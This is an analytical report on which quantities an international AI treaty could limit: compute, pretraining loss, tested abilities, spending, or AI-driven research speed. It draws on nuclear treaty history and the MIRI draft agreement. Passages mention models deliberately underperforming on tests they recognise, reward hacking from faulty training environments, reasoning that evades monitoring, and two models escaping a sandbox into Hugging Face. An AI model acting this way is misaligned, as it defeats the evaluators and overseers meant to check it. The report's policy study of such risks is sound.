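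The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the yield, or explosive power, of underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the State Department wanted a lower limit and the Defense Department a higher one, and that American and Soviet leaders settled it at a summit. The number did not come from any calculation of danger, but it was a real restriction. Between 1972 and 1976, the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests above 150 kilotons and the United States at least 13.

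FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* argues that the treaty's limit on test yield mattered because it stopped both sides from testing very powerful weapons. But designers could test a warhead at reduced power and calculate how it would perform at full power. The American W88 warhead, developed while the limit applied, has a reported yield of about 475 kilotons, more than three times the largest permitted test. The limit therefore made powerful new warheads harder to develop but did not prevent them. The parties could also carry out as many tests below the limit as they liked.

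Measuring yield was also difficult. A seismometer records shaking, and converting that into kilotons requires assumptions about the rock. The harder rock at the Soviet test site absorbed less of the blast than the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion shook distant instruments more. American analysts did not correct for this well enough and overestimated Soviet yields, while British analysts came closer. The negotiators had expected some trouble and agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) still alleged that the Soviet Union had broken the limit, and criticised the lack of guaranteed verification. Ifft writes that it is still unknown whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded 150 kilotons.

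The treaty eventually produced better verification. In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The visitors ran a cable down a hole near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the rising shock wave crushed the cable. The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with this method added. By then, both sides had observed the limit for more than 14 years without the checks they had called essential.

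The negotiators also avoided having to judge intentions. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to dig canals and put out oil-well fires, and nobody could tell from the explosion whether it had also helped weapons designers. A companion treaty therefore counted any explosion inside a declared test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. Peaceful explosions could be set off in groups totaling up to 1,500 kilotons, but no single one could exceed 150 kilotons.

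It is harder to tell whether the threshold helped or delayed a complete ban. Ifft reports that supporters of testing feared it would lead to a complete ban, that many arms-control advocates thought it a distraction from one, and that both were partly right. Thirteen years later, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) were still arguing for a lower limit in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, while the Reagan administration rejected a complete ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. By then Russia and the United States had stopped testing, mainly because of decisions by Mikhail Gorbachev and Congress as the Cold War ended. The 1996 treaty has never entered into force, but Kimball (2025), in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, credits the norm against testing with impeding new warhead designs. Newsday reported that the American and Russian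 presidents both threatened to resume tests in late 2025.

### How long the corrections took

| Limit | What it left open | Agreement that covered more of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship tonnage, 1922 | Number of cruisers | London treaty, 1930 | 8 years |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Warheads per missile, bombers | START, 1991 | 19 years |
| Test yield, 1974 | All tests below 150 kilotons | Comprehensive ban, 1996 (not in force) | 22 years |

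These delays would be too long for a compute cap. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would rise more than 6,500-fold in the eight years it took to limit cruisers, more than enough to close the thousandfold gap in the earlier examples. At the lowest estimate, 1.57-fold a year, it would still rise 37-fold. An AI treaty would need a much faster way to revise its limits than a new round of negotiations.

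The gaps lasted because at least one party wanted them, and ignorance had little to do with the delays in closing them. Delegates in Washington tried to limit cruisers and failed, and American officials knew that SALT I encouraged MIRVs. The same could happen with AI if, for example, the country with the best post-training methods agreed to cap only pretraining.

### How far the comparison goes

Several writers on AI policy cite these treaties for different purposes. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, part of a draft AI treaty, cites the 1963 test ban, the Washington treaty's list of ships to be scrapped, and START's warhead limit as precedents. These show that states have accepted detailed limits, but not whether the limits reduced the danger. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a drafter of an AI treaty says only that past agreements show the idea isn't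 crazy, though they don't make it normal or easy. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* treats the Washington treaty as a warning about compliance rather than effectiveness, because a country can leave and rearm while its former partners remain bound.

Daley comes closest to addressing the question of proxies. He thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination. He does not think compute can serve as "a permanent proxy", because algorithms are improving and models can reason for longer.

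Nuclear weapons had less of this problem. A warhead's explosive power doesn't grow because somebody writes better software, so a limit of 6,000 warheads kept most of its meaning from one year to the next. It did not keep all of it, because missiles became more accurate. By a standard approximation, a warhead's ability to destroy a silo is proportional to

yield^(2/3) / (miss distance)²

Against a hardened target, halving a warhead's miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful, but the improvement would not show up in a count of warheads. Accuracy matters mainly against such targets, because an inaccurate warhead is just as dangerous to a city. In AI, by contrast, better methods can improve almost everything a model does.

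A launcher is also easier to see than a training run. A silo has one use, while Daley points out that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Inspectors who look closely enough to tell these uses apart may also learn secrets. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this trade-off, which affected nuclear inspections as well. The trade-off makes the progression from SALT to START harder to repeat, because each move to a better measure required closer inspection.

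The nuclear treaties could also tolerate larger errors. Daley notes that some of them rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. When each country has thousands of warheads, a few hundred that the rules don't cover change little. But if an AI treaty is meant to prevent even one catastrophic system, a single model outside its limit could make it fail.

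## Other quantities proposed for limits, and how well they track ability

AI developers have begun looking for a better quantity to limit than training compute, before any AI treaty exists. Nuclear negotiators, by comparison, took 19 years to move from limiting launchers to limiting warheads. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly over one candidate, pretraining loss. Other proposals would limit models by their tested abilities, regulate companies by their size or spending, or restrict how fast developers use AI to improve AI.

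A quantity limited by a treaty has to track dangerous ability closely, and outsiders have to be able to check it before a dangerous model exists. The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| What the limit applies to | How closely it follows dangerous ability | When outsiders could know it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Loosely, and less each year | Before training | Records of chips and running time |
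| Pretraining loss | Fairly closely among models with similar post-training, poorly among others | During pretraining | The model, and test data it has never seen |
| Tested abilities | Most closely, if the tests bring out what the model can do | After training, or at intervals during it | The model and expert testers |
| A company's size or research spending | Loosely | Before training | Honest accounts |
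| Use of AI in AI research | Closely for runaway self-improvement, hardly at all for misuse | While the research is going on | People inside the company |

### Pachocki's proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the industry's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. A model that predicts data well can also be used to compress it, because a program can store the tokens the model expects in very few bits. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, and therefore wants companies to measure compression in a common way.

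Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An examiner gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate". The examiner does the same for every token in the test data and takes the average:

loss = average of −ln(p)

If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.693. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity and measures it on a fixed set of its own source code that it keeps out of training. The last column of the table converts each loss back into a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

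| Model | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki links these seemingly small steps to large changes in what models can do. The first made fluent conversation possible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki says he doesn't know which abilities will come next and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. He proposes that companies commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other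 measurements. They would not cross a limit until people had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed perplexity as a shared measure on November 30. They did not say where to set the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

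### Why loss registers progress that compute misses

A better pretraining method might let a developer train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, but the model's loss would be the same. Better methods therefore reduce the compute needed to reach a loss limit without improving the best model the limit permits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who called loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

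The earlier formula for how long a compute cap holds can also roughly estimate how much longer a loss limit would last. If methods improve tenfold a year, threefold from pretraining and about 3.3-fold from post-training, a compute cap set a thousand times below the danger level lasts three years. A loss limit that starts equally far below it lasts about 5.7 years, because only the post-training gains count against it. The split between pretraining and post-training is invented, and a loss limit gains less over a compute cap when a larger share of progress comes from post-training.

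Developers can also learn a model's loss early. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller models, and a developer can stop pretraining when loss reaches the limit, before any reinforcement learning begins. Loss has also kept falling for years, while ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the top.

Pretraining loss has recently fallen much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.732, the figure for OpenAI's unreleased model, to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four months. At the older rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half years to reach 0.68.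 If the faster trend is real, governments have very little time to negotiate a limit above Pachocki's range. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Nobody knows which loss corresponds to which danger. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. So a treaty limit of 0.70 would be a guess, much as 10^26 FLOP was.

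### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and called loss an excellent research tool that has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Kaplan wrote that a model's total training compute is now a far worse indicator of its ability than its loss is, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He thinks a developer that put no limit on the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any one training run.

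The first drawback is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which can greatly raise a model's ability after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into a single scale using Ho and colleagues' method, according to the notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its units are arbitrary, but a higher score means a more capable model.

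| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137, and permitted o3, which scored 149. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279 on Anthropic's own test data, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. A cap has to limit the most a model can do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates only the least a model can do.

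Data from outside Anthropic support this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public version of the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. For most of that time, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A 2023 treaty with a limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have allowed o3 and every gain from reasoning that it represents.

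Kaplan's figures for 2026 support loss as a measure of ability more than his argument does. 机器之心 reports both numbers for seven recent Anthropic models, three of them unreleased.

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
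| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among these seven models, the one with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 possible pairs. In the other pair, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the August model despite a higher loss. Loss probably tracks scores this closely partly because Anthropic now gives all its leading models a great deal of reinforcement learning, so they differ less in what loss doesn't measure. The seven also come from one company within a few months, and later models have better pretraining and post-training, so the pattern doesn't prove that lower loss caused the higher scores.

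If a treaty limited loss, loss might no longer track ability as well. As with a compute cap, every ambitious developer would train right up to the limit, so loss would no longer help inspectors find the most capable model.

### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a loss limit is easy to game. Developers usually want good scores, but under a limit they would benefit from seeming to predict text badly. For example, they normally shrink each adjustment to the model near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change how they do this. They could also add other goals to the training, use a design that doesn't predict one token at a time, or let the test data's format differ from what the model is used to. Kaplan thinks the model could still be just as good after reinforcement learning.

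Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses nothing by making it worse. But to lower its model's capability score, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie to auditors. Goodhart's law would apply even with full compliance, because a company that sincerely obeyed the limit would still choose the training method that left the most room below it.

Because the loss curve is so flat, a small distortion in the measured loss could hide a large increase in compute. If the 2.4 percent fall in loss between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP also held on OpenAI's test data, a trick that raised the measured loss by about 0.02 could hide a tenfold increase. Inspectors could undo some tricks by briefly training the model on ordinary text before measuring its loss, but they would need full access to the model.

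On the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers could easily raise perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities they care about. David Manheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, though he agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score on a particular dataset would be trivial.

### Whether a loss limit would push companies into riskier training

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would give companies a reason to use smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, or to slip ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. Kaplan considers this path more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. Anthropic runs thousands of them, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of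 doing what people want. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Anthropic also compared four models post-trained in the same batch. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against its developers' intentions. Lower scores are better.

| Model, from the weakest pretrained model to the strongest | Misalignment score |
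|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The stronger the pretrained model, the better it behaved. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The comparison also covers only half of the argument, because Anthropic varied the size of the pretrained model. A loss limit would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning on a small model, and these four scores don't measure the effect of that.

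Pachocki has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. He also expects them to become better at noticing when they are being tested. Kaplan accepts that this is happening. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less readable, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning on request better than earlier models could. Kaplan responds that better pretraining will also improve the models that do the monitoring. That is plausible but untested at the losses that concern Pachocki, and a monitor may gain less from better pretraining than the model it monitors.

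Both may be right, since each describes the danger of letting one stage of training get ahead of the other. A treaty could limit both stages, but nobody has proposed a measure for reinforcement learning that works as loss does for pretraining. Compute is a weak measure of reinforcement learning because, as described earlier, a small amount can add a great deal of ability.

A loss limit would not stop research either. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, repeats Anthropic's warning that companies could spend the time under the limit finding better ways to train models. Stein-Perlman adds that this progress would build up, and that if China stole it, the companies would probably stop observing the limit at once.

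### Comparing one company's loss with another's

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) raised the more practical problem that companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, and their −ln(p) values add up to 1,200 for each. If the first company splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the second into 1,600, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. With a limit of 0.8, the first company could keep training while the second would have to stop. A simple comparison on OpenAI's scale would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit.

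OpenAI staff members replied that they had not proposed a specific rule and that adjusting for tokens was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both companies the same score. Part of Manheim's complaint was that others should not have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

The choice of test data is harder to settle. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own data, which is why OpenAI's figures run from 0.73 to 0.99 and Anthropic's from 0.225 to 0.313. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. A common limit needs the same test data for every developer, and none of them can have trained on it. Rival states would have to keep the data secret from each other's developers but still run each other's models on it, which requires unusual access.

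Loss measured on source code may also be a poor guide to a model's ability in other subjects. A developer could train a model on less code and more biology, and it would score worse on OpenAI's test but do better on questions about pathogens. For a specialised model such as Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, the score would be meaningless. A treaty would need several test sets and a limit for each.

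### Limits on tested abilities

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a score for the trained model's general ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Many companies already have capability thresholds in their safety policies. Developers set these thresholds by specifying in advance which abilities would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, according to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

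The best argument for such limits is that they use a much more direct measure of danger than compute. For biological weapons, the Forum describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. If those with help succeed more often, the test has detected something close to the danger itself, whether the model's ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better data.

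But small trials are imprecise. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate rises by 20 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35 points. If a treaty banned models that raised the rate by more than 15 points, the two sides could look at the same trial and disagree about whether the model was legal. A larger trial would be more precise but would take more people and time.

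The main objection is that the test comes after somebody has built the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was already in internal use and scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for the best released model. A test at release would have come too late to affect what that model did inside the company. Examiners could test unfinished models at intervals during training, using loss to decide when. But the developer would have to pause for each test, and tests before the reinforcement learning stage would still miss abilities that only that stage brings out.

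A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which could let it stay under a capability threshold that it would exceed in ordinary use. Companies lose business when their models score low, as Kaplan points out, but this only partly protects against manipulation because it applies to general ability. Few customers pay for help with pathogens, so a developer could suppress that ability in testing without losing sales, and someone who obtained the model might restore it by fine-tuning.

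Checking from abroad is harder still. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who can test unreleased models. Companies may accept such evaluators from an independent organisation in their own country. A treaty between rivals would have to give similar access to examiners whom the other government trusts, and those examiners would see the country's most valuable models.

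### Rules triggered by a company's size or spending

Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. California's SB 53 does this in part through its $500 million revenue test. A law or treaty could drop the compute threshold and cover everything built by companies above a certain revenue or research budget.

A rule based on research spending would close the gaps left by internal models, distilled models and models trained with unusually little compute. If a model below 10^26 FLOP broke into another company, it would no longer matter how its developer had counted the operations. Spending also reflects more of what goes into a model than a single training run does. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A research budget includes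 all of these, and accountants can check it before anyone trains a model.

The main objection to a rule based on company size is that size is a poor guide to what any particular model can do. DeepSeek reported that training R1 from its pretrained model cost $294,000, which a small company could afford. A military laboratory may have no revenue at all. A large company could also avoid the rule by paying an independent contractor or setting up a smaller firm, so the rule would need to count linked companies together.

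Company size still makes sense as a trigger for inspections, because the largest developers are the most likely to reach a dangerous ability first. A fixed cap on spending would work less well than a fixed cap on compute, because better chips would weaken it as well as better methods. If methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, as Epoch AI estimates, a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year. Developers under a spending cap set a thousand times below the danger level could then reach that level in 4.6 years, compared with 6.3 years under a compute cap. The parties could tighten the spending cap every year, but they would have to estimate both rates to know by how much.

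### Limits on using AI to improve AI

Speed limits would slow the process by which AI systems help build their successors, whereas all the limits so far apply to a model or a company at a given moment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, makes speed limits one of five principles for American legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Amodei aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

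One version would set a waiting period. After training a new model that advances the frontier, a company could not use it for AI research for a fixed number of days, during which evaluators would examine it. The company's older models could go on working. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old ones do, and the wait lasts w days, it delays the next model by

w × (1 − 1/s)

provided the old models don't finish the work first. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research at the old pace, and the wait is 30 days. If the new model doubles the speed, the work takes 75 days instead of 60. If it makes research ten times as fast, the work takes 39 days instead of 12. The same rule therefore costs a company 15 days in the first case and 27 in the second, and slows progress most when AI is speeding it up most.

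The best argument for a speed limit is that automated research could make methods improve much faster than they ever have, and the faster methods improve, the sooner a compute cap fails. A waiting period limits that acceleration directly, whether the gains come from pretraining or afterwards. Stein-Perlman also argues that limiting AI research is more important than limiting training runs or abilities alone. He ranks deployment delays second among his preferred policies, after compute caps.

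The main objection is that AI research done by models is hard to define and hard for outsiders to observe. The same model can write software for customers and for experiments. Asking it to find a bug in a training program probably counts as AI research, but asking it to summarize a published paper may not. Outsiders can't tell which of these jobs the chips are doing, so evaluators would have to read the company's internal records. They would also have to decide which models advance the frontier.

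A rule based on the speed of progress itself would avoid some of these definitions but would depend heavily on how people measured speed. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss falling about seven times as fast in 2026 as before, while the capability index did not accelerate as much. Inspectors using loss might therefore declare a breach when inspectors using the index would not. Lorica suggests tracking how much of model development AI does, alongside how well people can monitor it, but that share is also hard to quantify in a way that two governments would accept.

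Companies have taken some steps without waiting for a law. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and said it would put the effort into security and alignment research. The delay helps only if that research makes the next model safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

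Even a strictly observed speed limit would not remove the dangers that don't depend on self-improvement. If a finished model can guide someone through making a pathogen, delaying its successor by a month does not make it safer. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a ban on using them for research would not by itself have kept them in their sandbox.

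## Treaty drafts built to close the gap, and estimates of how much risk they would remove

No single quantity both tracks dangerous ability closely and can be checked by outsiders before training. Recent treaty drafts therefore combine several limits, usually relying mainly on a cap on training compute and adding other rules for the risks it doesn't cover.

Earlier proposals were simpler. In 2023 Andrea Miotti proposed a global compute cap, which would ban the development of any system trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, would instead require developers above a compute threshold to accept audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks looked unacceptable. This would spare harmless large models, but auditors would have to recognise a danger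 in time, and models below the threshold would not be audited.

### The MIRI agreement and its numbers

MIRI's governance team has written a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. The team thinks that could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join them. The draft limits training as follows.

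| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in advance, and the governing body can pause it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 | Banned |

The rules count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. They also count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so the last row applies to all existing models.

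MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for these numbers. MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can test those before training. It says "nobody knows" how high a compute limit would be too high. Scaling laws don't help much, partly because they assume methods and data stay the same. AI companies have said they can't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

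The team therefore set the cap below the training compute of models that already existed and had not caused a catastrophe. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. The lower limit of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists won't exceed it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

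This justification is better than those for the American and European thresholds because experience with real models supports it, but that experience covers only the methods of 2025. MIRI calls the cap a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data available when the agreement begins. MIRI is also betting that secret research won't later make 10^22 FLOP enough.

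Efficiency gains have already used up the margin. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 is equivalent to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at August 2025 efficiency. If it grows tenfold each year, the equivalent is about 2 × 10^25. Either way, the cap would now permit models better than DeepSeek-V3. To restore the original margin, negotiators would have to lower the cap to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in the first case or 5 × 10^22 in the second. MIRI expected some of this, because it imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after the draft, and it describes the thresholds as a best guess that negotiators should revisit.

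### What the other rules add

A cap on single runs leaves developers several other ways to make more capable models. The agreement has a rule for most of them.

| Way around the cap | Rule in the MIRI agreement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Improve existing models with more training | Post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP | Lost improvements to useful models |
| Train a series of models just below the cap | Approval for each run above 10^22 | Developers must show foreign inspectors their code and data |
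| Train on chips that nobody monitors | Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, must keep them in declared facilities | Many small owners must move their chips |
| Use spare compute for forbidden training or experiments | Inspectors monitor what the chips do | Access to commercial and perhaps military data centres |
| Find more efficient training methods | Research ban, and a list of permitted methods | Lost science and surveillance of researchers |
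| Design more efficient chips | Ban on that research too | Computing stays more expensive |

The post-training limit would stop reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4's, but developers can improve models with much less compute. DeepSeek's reasoning stage for R1 took only about 10^23 FLOP. Distilling R1 into a smaller model took far less than 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could do that without seeking permission. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many of them had released the weights. The agreement would let people keep using these models, and many could still improve considerably through training that it permits.

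The draft also does less to address biological weapons than superintelligence. Evo 2 and ESM3 both took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, so their developers would need an exemption to train similar models. But the governing body can grant exemptions for medical technology, and the draft encourages research on drug discovery. A model the size of AlphaFold 2 would need no approval.

### Why limits on chips reach further than limits on runs

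Training, experiments and inference all use the same hardware, so a limit on chips restricts the total compute available for all three, while a limit per run restricts only the largest single use. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Under a treaty that limits only the size of each run, their owner could do more than 1,200 such runs in a year, or spend the same compute on testing new methods, generating training data or running agents. An owner with 1,000 H100s has a hundredth as much compute for all these uses.

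The MIRI agreement uses only part of this advantage. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, may limit yearly chip production, but the agreement sets no maximum number of chips. It mainly regulates where chips are and what they are used for. Owners must declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s within 120 days and switch off any cluster whose use inspectors can't determine.

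Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to reach 10^22. At the same speed, they would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in 73 days. A company with half a million dollars' worth of legal, undeclared chips could therefore do a forbidden post-training run in under three months, and its government could not rely on chip declarations to detect it. The drafters considered a smaller cluster size, but they expect even a 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce because clusters of fewer than 100 chips are difficult to find.

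Inspectors could distinguish training from inference in declared facilities partly by checking the cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could run models but not train them. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because much of its compute goes into generating attempts at problems, which is ordinary inference.

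Inference on existing models stays legal. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that those models did not obviously seem capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence. That judgment is now doubtful, because OpenAI has since run about 10,000 agents on one model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and AI companies use their models heavily in their own research. Scher and colleagues warned that if models could automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, with more invasive inspection. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 would probably need those controls from the start.

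### Banning research

The research ban is the most unusual part of the draft and probably matters most to how long the treaty would keep working. It covers research on methods that make general models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if a treaty limited only compute, better methods would keep making AI more capable.

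The drafters worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Another such jump might come with little warning, and an entirely different kind of AI might need far less compute from the start.

If the ban worked, it would extend the treaty's lifetime more than a stricter cap could. If it cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a cap set a thousand times below the danger level would last 17 years instead of 6.3. Without the ban, making the cap ten times stricter would add only about two years.

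A ban on research into better AI methods is much harder to check than a ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred matter most. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. But tens of thousands more people attend the main AI conferences, and useful research often needs little hardware. In separate work, Barnett, one of the drafters, found that half of the pretraining innovations in a sample needed no more than eight H100s. The agreement lets anyone keep sixteen without declaring them. The ban would probably stop companies from openly pursuing better methods, which accounts for a large part of the progress, but it would do less to stop a few determined people.

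The drawbacks are also greatest here. States would have to watch researchers who have done nothing wrong, and scientists would lose methods that could have made harmless models cheaper. Scher and colleagues answer that people would be more at risk of authoritarian rule if a handful of executives controlled a superintelligence. That may be so, but it supports the treaty only if the treaty would prevent such a superintelligence from being built.

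### Changing the limits

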